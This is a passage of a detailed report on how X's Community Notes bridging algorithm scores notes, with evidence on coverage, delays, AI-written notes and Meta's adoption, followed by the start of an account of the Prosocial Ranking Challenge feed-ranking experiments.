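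This effect depends on how many times the loss counts each note's penalty. Goyal and colleagues count it once, but Selvam and colleagues write the penalties inside the sum over ratings, so a note's penalty grows with every rating it receives. Taken literally, that version would shrink all scores by the same proportion, however many ratings a note had.

New raters are a weak point. Regularization keeps a newcomer's viewpoint near zero until there are enough ratings to estimate it. The viewpoint product is then also near zero, so the model attributes almost none of the newcomer's approval to slant. It effectively treats new raters as neutral, and neutral raters affect the score most. The 2022 version reduced this problem by ignoring contributors with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five.

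### Filters and later additions

In the 2022 version, the software ran the factorization twice. The first run gave each note a provisional label. The software then removed raters who had agreed with those labels less than 66% of the time, counting only early ratings that they could not have copied from published results. It also removed people whose own notes had done badly. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The second run then produced the final scores.

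The filters protect the scores from careless raters, but they can conflict with the aim of diverse approval. Someone who often disagrees with the provisional labels loses all influence, whether they are careless or have an unusual outlook. A small group that sees things differently from both main camps could lose many of its raters this way.

X has since added more layers around the core model. Selvam and colleagues list a detector for cliques of contributors who rate together, a component they call "predictive flip modeling", and a stabilization period in which a provisionally helpful note collects more ratings. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X announced a pilot of a new way to aggregate ratings in November 2025 in response to criticism that notes appear too slowly.

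### The Birdwatch experiments

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm on Twitter users who were not Birdwatch contributors. They randomly assigned some people to see a potentially misleading tweet alone and others to see it with a note, and asked both groups whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweet and the note and said whether the note was helpful.

In December 2021 they used a survey of 7,387 people and 38 notes to compare several ways of selecting notes. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule the reduction was 22%, the same as for the whole set of notes. Matrix factorization also did better on perceived helpfulness:

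| Share who found the notes at least somewhat helpful | 84% rule | Matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% | 75% |
| Independents | 41% | 51% |
| Republicans | 35% | 47% |

A bridging algorithm should produce this pattern, with the largest gains among the people who liked the old selection least. But the Republican figure for matrix factorization has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the size of that gain is very uncertain. The team also used this survey to pick the winning algorithm, and an algorithm picked this way usually looks better than it is.

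A second survey, of 15,935 people in April 2022, is a fairer test of the effect on beliefs. It used 46 new notes, some slightly below the display threshold, and found that they reduced agreement by 26%. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Overall, 64% of respondents found the notes helpful, including 78% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans. This 30-point gap is large for notes that the algorithm selected for appealing to both sides. The survey did not include notes chosen by the 84% rule, so the evidence that bridging works better than simple voting comes from the smaller first comparison.

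The surveys also asked whether the tweet was accurate, and notes made no significant difference to the answers. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept the correction but still call the tweet accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth. They may be right, but the headline results still depend on which survey question is used to judge the notes.

The live test ran from July to September 2022, with 20% of US users eligible to see notes. People who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. In one two-week window, users retweeted 0.23% of the noted tweets they saw, compared with 0.33% in the control group. This is good evidence that notes reduce sharing, but not evidence for bridging in particular, because the control group saw no notes, and notes selected by the old rule might have had a similar effect.

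### Giving more weight to raters who track quality

Once the model has accounted for leniency and viewpoint, it treats every remaining opinion as equally informative. Goyal and colleagues propose to change this with one more number for each rater, ρ_u:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u · f_n

Their method is called Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization. If a contributor's ratings rise and fall with the quality of notes, as estimated from everyone's ratings, ρ_u is above 1. It is close to zero for someone who rates at random or purely by political side. The ordinary model is the special case in which ρ_u is 1 for everyone. The score becomes a weighted average:

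i_n = (sum of ρ_u × d) / (sum of ρ_u² + λ)

Suppose three careful raters with ρ_u = 1.2 each have d = 0.6, and two careless ones with ρ_u = 0.5 each have d = −0.2. If we ignore λ, equal weighting gives the note a score of 1.4/5 = 0.28. The new formula gives 1.96/4.82 = 0.41, just enough for X to show the note.

Goyal and colleagues found that a more obvious remedy, trusting raters whose behaviour the model predicts well, would give the most partisan raters the most influence. This is because someone who always votes with her side is highly predictable.

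They tested their method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Quality sensitivity appears to be a real trait, since estimates from two random halves of each contributor's ratings had a correlation of 0.41 overall and 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings. The new weights change most raters' influence only slightly. The median rater keeps almost exactly the standard influence, and the bottom 1% have less than half of it.

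The new method's main benefit is speed, as it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy as the standard model. It also reduced the effect of simulated coordinated attacks. But "accuracy" means closeness to the same model's estimate a few days later, so a model that quickly reached a stable but wrong estimate would also score well. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this and add a test on artificial data with known note quality. When 30% of the artificial raters ignored quality, the new method reduced the error from 0.194 to 0.143. This test is useful, although they built the data on the same assumptions as their method.

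It is unclear whether ρ_u measures judgment or conformity. Goyal and colleagues reply that the viewpoint term absorbs ideological dissent, so partisans do not lose influence just for being partisan. An expert who spots a flaw that others miss would gain influence if later raters agreed with her, but would lose influence if they never did, even though she was right.

### A divide learned from ratings

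Baxter, a machine learning engineer who led the work on the algorithm, says that the axis is "purely based on people's voting histories". The algorithm does not use labels for who is on the left or the right, so X does not have to ask contributors about their politics, and the method can run in countries with very different party systems.

The algorithm's axis is whatever best explains disagreement among the people who rate notes. They are volunteers who choose what to rate, and their main disagreement may not be the one that matters most to the public. The surveys offer some reassurance, because notes that bridged the learned divide also appealed more to Republicans, even though the algorithm had no data on party affiliation. But the surveys covered only the United States, and Wojcik and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results hold elsewhere.

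### One dimension for many disagreements

A single axis can miss a second divide, so a note that reflects a prejudice both sides share can pass this test too. If 10% of the raters on each side belong to a religious minority and rate a note about their religion not helpful, while everyone else rates it helpful, both sides still average 0.9. In the simple model without regularization, the note's score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, well above the threshold.

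The designers used one dimension because most contributors have rated only a tiny fraction of all notes, and with so little data, additional dimensions may fit noise. In the Birdwatch data, a second dimension reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. Wojcik and colleagues expected to add dimensions as more people joined, but X still used one in 2026, for what Selvam and colleagues call practical reasons.

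Goyal and colleagues defend using one dimension by pointing out that a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes in the US Congress. This is weak support for a worldwide system, whose contributors also argue about wars and religion. Chuai and colleagues offer better evidence, from X itself. They described each rater by 200 numbers instead of one and measured how similar pairs of raters were. The distribution of similarities had two peaks, which suggests that raters fall into distinct camps even when the model allows for many kinds of disagreement.

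Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that using a single dimension loses more predictive accuracy than it seemed to in 2022. On their data, a second dimension reduced the standard model's squared prediction error from 0.082 to 0.071, while their quality weights reduced it only to 0.079. However, the second dimension made early scores less reliable. After 20 ratings, a note's score was further from its later value with two dimensions than with one, and it became closer only after about 160 ratings. More dimensions would probably describe contributors better but make X wait longer before showing a note.

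### Agreement and accuracy

The model estimates whether people with different viewpoints find a note helpful, not whether the note is true, and people on both sides can be wrong. For their second survey, Wojcik and colleagues started with 103 notes that scored at least 0.3, but had to remove three because of factual errors on matters of broad public interest.

Baxter replies that agreement across a divide is good evidence of accuracy. A false note that favors one side will usually annoy the other, so people who disagree about most things tend to agree only on notes that are accurate. A typical example is a note saying that a video of a bombing is two years old and comes from another conflict. Baxter and colleagues also cite a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that reviewed notes on COVID-19 vaccines and found them highly accurate.

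This argument is convincing for partisan falsehoods, but it doesn't cover popular misconceptions that both sides share, where the check is weakest. Baxter says that the algorithm "almost works better in a polarized setting". He explains that people accept notes with weaker writing and sources when everyone already agrees about a topic.

The opposite error is a correct note that stays hidden because one side rejects it. Coleman, who leads the product, accepts this as a consequence of the goal of informing people. He doubts that showing a correct note is useful if it will not inform anyone, and thinks that a note people consider biased may reduce trust in the whole system. The designers also avoid the phrase "fact check".

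The April 2022 survey gives some reason to doubt Coleman's argument. Fewer than half of the Republicans found the notes helpful, yet the notes reduced Republicans' agreement with misleading claims about as much as Democrats'. So a note can apparently inform people who do not find it helpful, and a rule based on approval will hide some notes that would have worked. However, all the notes in the survey had fairly high scores, and strongly one-sided notes might be less effective.

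A note can also disappear after readers have seen it if it loses approval, because the software keeps recalculating scores as new ratings arrive. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024 later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Once a note was visible, contributors whose views differed from its author's gave it more negative ratings. Some of these notes may have deserved removal, but notes on posts about politics and health were more likely to disappear than others, and a missing correction on these topics can do a lot of harm.

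## Community Notes in use: coverage, speed, effects and copies on other platforms

Most notes never appear, which is a more common problem than displayed notes later disappearing. Selvam and colleagues counted 1.85 million notes in X's public data up to January 2025. Only 7.9% had "helpful" status, 4.0% had "not helpful" status, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. About 60% of the 126.9 million ratings were "helpful", but a note needs more than a high average rating to pass a bridging test.

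### Coverage

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, gives newer figures based on 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. In 2025 X began to let developers connect AI programs that write notes, which human contributors rate in the usual way. The table lists AI and human writers separately.

| | All notes to January 2025 | Notes by people, September 2025 to March 2026 | Notes by AI, same months |
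|---|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 1.85 million | 392,451 | 31,464 |
| Helpful, so displayed | 7.9% | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Not helpful | 4.0% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Needs more ratings | 88.1% | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| No status yet | – | 7.4% | 8.2% |

X displayed 9.6% of the newer notes overall. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite a peak share of 13.1% in March 2024 and a fall to 8.2% by May 2025.

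These percentages describe individual notes, but contributors often write several for the same post, and readers need only one. Of the posts on which someone had proposed a note by January 2025, 13.55% got a displayed note, according to figures that Truong and colleagues cite. This figure excludes misleading posts on which nobody proposed a note.

Before the 2024 US election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that tracks online speech, examined 283 posts with misleading claims about the election. Fortune (2024) reports that accurate notes had been written for 209 of them (74%) but were not displayed.

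NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, published a worse figure two weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), NewsGuard keeps a database of claims it has debunked, 27 of them about the midterms. On 19 October it reviewed 189 posts on X that matched these claims. By the next day, 13 had a note and 176 (93.1%) had none. One of the 176, which presented a two-hour extension of voting in Dallas County, Texas, as proof of fraud, had been up for more than seven months and had over 270,000 views. X did not respond to a request for comment from the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*.

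NewsGuard's 93.1% is a fair measure of how often X corrected these particular falsehoods, but it doesn't apply to misleading posts in general, because NewsGuard chose claims about a US election, where agreement between the parties is hardest to get. An earlier NewsGuard study found notes on 32% of 250 posts with false narratives about the Israel-Hamas war. Those were the posts with the most engagement, which probably attract more raters, so the two results don't show that coverage got worse.

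### Why a note stays hidden

A misleading post can lack a note because nobody wrote one, because too few people rated the proposed note, because the two sides disagreed about it, or because the proposed notes were bad. The bridging rule directly blocks a note only when the two sides disagree. NewsGuard's count doesn't distinguish between these causes, so it cannot show how many more misleading posts would get notes under a different formula.

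*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case with a fairly clear cause. On the night of 3 June 2026, the Associated Press's automatic feed of results from the Los Angeles mayoral primary first added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates. A minute later it added the votes for the others, including Spencer Pratt, a conservative, who got 21,870, more than either of his main rivals. Someone took a screenshot during that minute, and posts saying that Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes spread as evidence of fraud.

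DiResta found 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results. The US Attorney in Los Angeles, who serves in the Trump administration, had also called the claim false. None of the 60 notes appeared. They had plenty of ratings, and NoteTracker, a dashboard that separates deadlocked notes from neglected ones, classified nearly all of them as deadlocked.

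The algorithm worked as its designers intended here. One side's rejection is enough to hide a note, whatever the county's records show. DiResta concludes that a party with a strong motive to believe a rumour can block a basic correction. She supports Community Notes as a complement to fact-checking and thinks it works very well on scams, AI-generated images and miracle cures, which no party has a reason to defend.

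R Street's data give some indication of how common deadlock is. X's software blocks a note if its early support comes too much from one side, and the note then keeps the status "needs more ratings", even if dozens of people have rated it. Of the 31,464 AI-written notes, 71.5%, or about 22,500, had this status. R Street counted 7,040 that had too few ratings, so the software must have blocked the other 15,500 or so. Deadlock therefore held back about two-thirds of the AI notes with this status. In its own summary, R Street mostly blames a shortage of ratings, which fits poorly with these figures. R Street does not give the same split for notes by people, and more of those may have had too few ratings.

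The split also matters for R Street's most hopeful estimate, which is that 6,193 more AI notes would appear if raters got to the 7,040 neglected ones, roughly doubling the number on display. R Street bases this figure on the 88.8% success rate among AI notes with a final verdict. But a blocked note has no final verdict, so R Street is assuming that the software would block none of the 7,040. If they instead appeared at the same rate as AI notes that X has already displayed, rejected or blocked, about 26% would appear, or roughly 1,800.

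More ratings would still help, especially from people on the side that a post rarely reaches. DiResta points out that a note's raters are mostly people who saw the post. If a post circulates mainly on one side, a good note on it may get too few approving ratings from the other.

### Delay and its effect on sharing

Among notes that reached a verdict in R Street's data, the median wait was about six hours. A quarter took more than 15 hours and a tenth took more than about 45, which pulls the average up to 21 or 22 hours. Truong and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours for the period up to January 2025. The system seems to be getting faster: the monthly median fell from about 7.5 hours to 5 during R Street's study. But R Street measures from when a contributor submits a note, so its figures exclude the time it takes someone to notice the post and write the note. Columbia Journalism Review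 describes a misleading post about vaccines that got its note after twelve days.

Notes can also do harm before they are approved, because contributors can see the drafts. One draft falsely claimed that an MSNBC video of a large crowd at a recent protest in Boston was from 2017. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the note was never approved, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz used it in a post that he later deleted.

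How much good a note can do depends largely on how soon it appears. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that posts get about 50% fewer reposts if a note appears within 12 hours, and less than 10% fewer if it appears after about 48. Part of this difference may come from the posts themselves, since a crude fake probably gets a note sooner than a subtle distortion. But most of it is to be expected, because posts get most of their reposts early. For example, if a false post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, 700 of them in the first six hours, a note that appears after six hours and halves all later sharing prevents 150 reposts, or 15% of the total.

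Low coverage reduces the benefit further. If all posts with a proposed note were equally popular, and a displayed note halved the reposts of each of the 13.55% that got one, total reposts across these posts would fall by about 7%.

The best evidence that notes change readers' behaviour is still the randomized Birdwatch test. Later research follows posts on the live platform. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, cite studies by Slaughter and colleagues and by Chuai and colleagues as evidence that notes reduce the spread of misinformation. Truong and colleagues, however, see only weak consensus on this, particularly early in a post's spread and for misinformation from influential users. The two positions are compatible, because a note can strongly affect the people who see it but arrive too late to change how far the post spreads.

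Notes may also affect trust. Community notes increased trust in fact-checking in a 2024 study by Drolsbach and colleagues, cited by Selvam and colleagues. Alimohammadi and colleagues report that users consider widely endorsed notes more trustworthy than a platform's own misinformation labels. A count of missing notes does not capture this advantage over plain warning labels.

### How ratings change after a note appears

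Chuai and colleagues also examined why so many displayed notes later disappear. They compared the ratings each note received in the four hours before and after it appeared. Ratings arrived 39% faster once a note was visible. The increase was about 90% for notes that later disappeared and 17% for notes that stayed.

Most of the new ratings were positive, even for the notes that disappeared. But people whose past ratings resembled those of the note's author became more favourable, while people with opposite records became less favourable. This second group gave only 7.9% of the ratings in this window. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the ratings that this group gave after a note appeared, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose more than those of the other notes. They conclude that notes disappear more because of ideological or strategic rating than because of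 poor quality.

This is plausible, but removing a note's harshest critics would raise the score of almost any note. A bridging algorithm is also supposed to require those critics' approval, so a note they turn against may have passed too early. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate personal bias, partisan disagreement and coordination in their data. Their stronger evidence is that opponents also turned against notes that cited high-quality sources.

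Notes were more likely to disappear from posts by verified accounts and accounts with many followers, where a correction would reach the most people. They were also more likely to disappear from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning ones.

### Contributors who learn to agree

In September 2022, X introduced a score for contributors called Rating Impact, which rises when their rating of a note matches the note's final status and falls when it does not. Contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes, and they lose the right to write if at least three of their last five notes end up "not helpful".

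The score should reward good judgment, but it also gives people a reason to guess what everyone else will decide. Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for this effect in ratings from June 2022 to May 2023, using the published algorithm to estimate each rater's viewpoint weekly. The share of raters on the smaller side of the divide fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change. Among those who remained on that side, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Posts on controversial topics also received fewer notes than other posts after the change.

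New members could have caused some of this shift, so the researchers also followed 1,202 people who were active both before and after the change. Beforehand, the match between a rater's viewpoint and a note's slant predicted the ratings well, with a correlation of 0.79. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.53.

Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret these results as strategic conformity. The timing fits, but there was no control group, and much else changed at Twitter in those months. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it started displaying notes on the main feed, and in December it expanded the system worldwide. The estimates of the average distance from the centre also have wide, overlapping margins of error. The correlation could also have fallen because raters became less partisan, though that explanation fits the drop in notes on controversial topics less well.

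The researchers propose to stop rewarding agreement. Their method subtracts the model's prediction from each rating and measures how much the remainder varies for each person:

weight of rater u = 1 / (variance of u's remainders)

A rater whose remainders typically differ from their average by 0.1 would get nine times the weight of one whose remainders differ by 0.3. A rater who regularly disagrees with the majority can keep full influence if the disagreement is steady. In X's data, this method predicted unseen ratings better than the deployed algorithm did.

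This proposal is open to Goyal and colleagues' objection that trusting predictable raters gives partisans the most influence. Better predictions would not solve this problem, because partisan voting is what the model predicts well. Goyal and colleagues' proposal is therefore the safer of the two.

### Errors with biased raters

In the real data, nobody knows which notes deserve to appear, so Truong and colleagues simulated raters and notes whose true qualities they had set themselves, and ran X's published code on the simulated ratings. In their first test, each of 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes. The algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and only 7% of the notes it displayed were unhelpful.

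It did much worse on data that resembled X's, with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. It hid more than 40% of the helpful notes under every condition the researchers tried, and more than 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. When the notes themselves were highly polarized, almost 80% of the notes it displayed were unhelpful. Both kinds of error increased when people mostly rated notes from their own side and decreased when they mostly rated notes from the other side. X could encourage people to rate notes from the other side by choosing which notes it shows to which raters.

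The 40% figure is less alarming than it looks, because many helpful notes in a simulation have a true score just above 0.40, and regularization is designed to hold such notes back when they have few ratings. The 80% figure would be far more serious, because regularization is meant to avoid bad notes. But it does not mean that 80% of real notes are wrong, since the simulation can count a note as unhelpful for being too one-sided even if everything in it is true. The 80% figure also conflicts with the high accuracy that the medical study found in real notes about COVID-19 vaccines.

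The simulated raters were biased but honest. Selvam and colleagues found in 2026 that coordinated groups could sometimes make it falsely appear that raters on opposing sides agreed. X has deployed mitigations.

### AI note writers

X displayed twice as large a share of the AI programs' notes as of people's notes. The programs' monthly output rose from 93 notes in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026, while people continued to write between 54,000 and 70,000 a month. By March, AI wrote 12.7% of new notes. R Street found that AI notes had the higher display rate in every main topic, including politics, where X displayed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human ones.

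Raters' reasons suggest why. They were less likely to call a rejected AI note argumentative or speculative than a rejected human one, and more likely to praise an accepted AI note for its sources. Every AI note had at least one link, compared with 88% of human notes. A neutral, well-sourced note gives neither side much to object to, and a developer can tune a program to write this way every time. AI notes also took up less of the raters' time, with 304 ratings submitted for each AI note that X displayed and 908 for each human one.

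AI writers and people chose different posts, so this comparison is not like-for-like. People often use notes to flag cryptocurrency spam, which AI writers mostly ignore. R Street did not compare notes on the same post, so some of the AI advantage may come from choosing easier posts. Choice of topic alone probably doesn't explain the nearly threefold gap within politics, although political posts also vary in how contested they are.

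AI writers are worst at deciding whether a post needs a note. Raters chose "note not needed" as a reason in half of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42% for notes by people. For example, one AI note correctly identified the origin of a meme character but was unnecessary because the post was obviously a joke. X's system lets AI writers submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, so they can't add neutral context to an accurate post as people can.

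Good writing did not end the deadlock in Los Angeles either. AI wrote 13 of the notes on the vote-count rumour without human help, and none appeared. DiResta found that X's own AI tool, which drafts notes for experienced contributors to edit, had confirmed that the screenshot was real and produced a note that seemed to support the false claim. The tool later corrected the note.

Seven AI accounts wrote more than 2,000 notes each, so together they produced at least 14,000 of the 31,464. X has not disclosed who runs these accounts or which models they use. The bridging rule limits how far an operator could push an obvious political slant, but not a bias that both sides share or don't notice. R Street Institute recommends more transparency about the operators. It also uses its findings to argue against European-style rules for content moderation, but the data can't support that argument because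 the study did not compare X with any platform under such rules.

### Meta's notes in the United States

Meta began testing notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in March 2025, using a rating system initially based on X's published algorithm. The notes replaced Meta's professional fact-checking programme in the US, which Mark Zuckerberg blamed for "too much censorship".

According to Engadget's *Facebook, Instagram and Threads will start testing Community Notes on March 18*, Meta often ranked a post lower after fact-checkers judged it false, but a Community Note does not affect a post's visibility. A fact-check could therefore protect people who never read it, whereas a note depends on readers seeing it and deciding not to share the post.

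A note can still reduce a post's reach indirectly, even without a rule that penalizes posts with notes. If the note makes people on X less willing to repost the post, the post's predicted engagement falls and the feed may show it to fewer people. The effect would be weaker for a post that people keep arguing about, because replies raise the post's ranking score.

Meta publishes an average of 240 notes a day in the United States. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms and found that about a quarter were about US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. Many others gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. A bridging rule does not prevent this, since people from both parties can approve of a note that doesn't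 correct anything.

By September 2026 Meta had more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 notes, and it said that more than 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, objects that this is only 0.036 published notes per contributor, and that people may give up if their notes never appear. There is some evidence for this on X, where contributors whose notes stay hidden are less likely to continue. The share of X's writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024, according to figures that Truong and colleagues cite.

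By number of notes, though, Meta's programme is not obviously worse than X's. X had about 1.4 million people enrolled in March 2026 and had displayed about 41,000 notes over the previous seven months, or roughly 200 a day worldwide. But Meta's three platforms carry a huge number of posts, and neither of its figures, 240 notes a day and 200 million viewers, measures the share of misleading posts that got a note.

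Outsiders can't calculate that share, because Meta publishes only a dashboard with about 40 notes from the past 24 hours. Mantzarlis collected the rest from a data feed behind the dashboard. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds, understood the company to have promised data "on par" with X's, including each note's ratings. Meta declined to tell Mantzarlis what it plans to share. Without the ratings, outsiders can't check whether the displayed notes have support from both sides, or how many accurate notes are stuck in a deadlock like the one in Los Angeles.

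### TikTok and YouTube

TikTok's version, Footnotes, had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025. Google has a similar system on YouTube. Truong and colleagues write that TikTok adopted the same core algorithm as X, but Selvam and colleagues know of no publicly disclosed bridging algorithms for fact-checking apart from those of X and Meta. It is also unclear whether a note on TikTok or YouTube directly lowers a video's ranking. X remains the only one of the four platforms whose notes and ratings researchers can study in full, so almost everything known about how bridging works at scale comes from X.

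### Expansion outside the United States

In November 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board how to decide which countries to leave out of an expansion of Community Notes. The board's March 2026 response, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, accepts that notes could improve online discussion if they have enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation. It also warns that they could contribute to real harm under repressive governments, during some elections, and in crises and armed conflicts.

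The warning is worth taking seriously. In a crisis, a delay of six hours can take up most of the time in which a note would be useful. People in a repressive state may not dare to contradict the government, even anonymously, and a bridging algorithm can't count approval that they are afraid to give. Tech Policy Press also reports a broader concern that, even in the best circumstances, the core design may be unsuitable as a platform's main tool against misinformation.

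Alongside Community Notes, Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, according to its *Community Notes PAO*. These removals cover some of the worst cases the board describes, but not the much larger amount of false material that fact-checkers used to label.

In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, including Mexico, Argentina and Venezuela. People there can sign up as contributors, but Meta is not publishing their notes yet. Meta says it will consider a full launch and a move away from fact-checking once it is "confident the product is working well" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America*). It has not given a date or said what result would make it confident.

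The board responded the next day by urging Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*. AFP, which wrote the article, has a stake in the outcome because Meta pays it to check facts in the region. But the point about sources is easy to verify on X, where Reuters, Snopes, PolitiFact and AFP's own fact-checking service are among the sites that AI note writers cite most. If Meta's withdrawal leaves some Latin American fact-checkers without enough money to continue, the volunteers who replace them will have fewer reliable sources to link to.

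## Alternative feeds tested on real users: the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and related experiments

Community Notes adds a correction to a post but doesn't set the order of the feed. Only the platform's operator controls that order, so some outside researchers test other rankings by paying volunteers to install a browser extension that rearranges posts after the platform sends them and before they appear on the screen. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used such an extension to compare five new rankings with the ordinary feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment had 9,386 US participants and ran around the 2024 presidential election.

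### How the experiment worked

When a participant opened a feed in Chrome on a computer, the extension collected up to 50 posts and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server could reorder, remove or add posts before it returned the list. Ads and posts without text stayed where they were. The control group's posts also went through the server, which returned them unchanged, so every group had the same delay.

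The recruiters screened about 255,000 people to get this sample. Of these, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Each person had a one-in-seven chance of getting each new ranking and a two-in-seven chance of joining the control group. Participants answered surveys when they signed up, in the week before the election on 5 November, and shortly before the inauguration on 20 January 2025. The extension also recorded how long they were active on each site.

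By the last survey, no participant had used a new feed for the study's full six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Two of the five rankings started on 6 September. The other three started in early October on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook. Facebook users in those three groups had therefore used the new feed for only a week or two at the pre-election survey and for about twelve weeks at the last one.

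The three later rankings won a competition among ideas submitted by researchers and judged by a panel of academics. Stray and colleagues chose the other two themselves. Both use classifiers made by Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for testing them.

### How the five rankings chose posts

*Uprank Bridging* orders posts and comments by how they are written. Jigsaw's classifiers estimate how strongly a text shows each of six qualities, and the score is the average:

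bridging = average of reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity

Affinity means a reference to interests or outlooks that the writer shares with someone else.

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* starts from the same average and subtracts two penalties:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The persuasion term covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and language that treats people as inferior or as outsiders. The toxicity term covers insults, threats, attacks on someone's identity and toxic language in general. Suppose a woman writes about losing her health insurance and blames everyone who votes for the other party. If her post scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity, its total is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.1. A polite question about insurance that scores 0.3 for bridging and has no penalties keeps its 0.3.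 *Uprank Bridging* would rank her post first, while the version with penalties would rank the question first. Both rankings moved posts by about 15 places on average in a list of 50, without adding or removing any.

*Add News* inserted stories from 95 news outlets that two rating services, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, consider reliable. The software gave half the weight to moderate outlets and a quarter each to left-leaning and right-leaning ones. It picked stories similar to posts already in the user's feed, so a user with many housing posts would get more housing news. The inserted stories made up at most 15% of a user's daily posts, and the software removed nothing to make room for them.

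*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the posts in a feed with posts that contradict people's assumptions about the two parties. It used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to find these among posts from several hundred accounts, pages and forums. The model's instructions gave examples such as a right-leaning person making "pro-choice" statements, or Texas producing more solar energy than California. The ranking excluded outrage bait, conspiracy theories and strongly partisan posts. It placed the surprising posts first, followed by posts that seemed out of character for their source, such as an argument the user would reject from an account she usually agrees with.

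*Diverse Approval* is the closest of the five to bridging in the strict sense. It replaced posts about political or social issues with others that a model predicted both parties would value. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each candidate post. The post's score was the lower of the two ratings, as under the minimum rule in the three-post example, but here the ratings were the model's estimates rather than real people's. A post needed a score of at least 3, so one rated 4 and 3 was eligible, but one rated 5 and 2 was not. If less than 15% of a feed was about political or social issues, the ranking also added eligible posts until the share reached 15%.

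### The pooled results

Stray and colleagues had committed in advance to analysing the five rankings together as well as separately. Together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The index combines how warmly people feel towards each party's supporters with how comfortable they are having friends from each party.

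On the warmth questions alone, people rated their own party an average of about 40 points higher than the other party on a 100-point scale, and this gap narrowed by 1.5 points. The gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the US over the past four decades, so Stray and colleagues compare the effect to reversing two and a half years of growth. But the reduction is significant only at the 10% level, and its margin of error runs from no change to 3 points, or about five years of growth.

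The result for the full index is stronger. It is significant at the 5% level, and it barely changes when the analysis includes people who kept the extension for just two days or is limited to those who kept it for two weeks. The team tested ten outcomes, so one result at this level could still be luck. That is less likely because four of the five rankings were meant to reduce polarization, so this was a natural place to expect an effect, and because the estimates for all five point in the same direction. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since all five rankings share a control group, and an unusual control group would push every estimate the same way.

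General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other side supports violence. The margin of error for support for partisan violence excludes a reduction of more than about 0.015 standard deviations, so feeling slightly warmer towards the other party did little or nothing to reduce that support.

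Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. They answered survey questions about whether, in the previous two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or come across content they considered bad for the world. Facebook used a version of the last question in its 2020 tests.

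### Differences between the rankings

In the table, the first two columns of results are in standard deviations and the last three are in minutes a day. Bold marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
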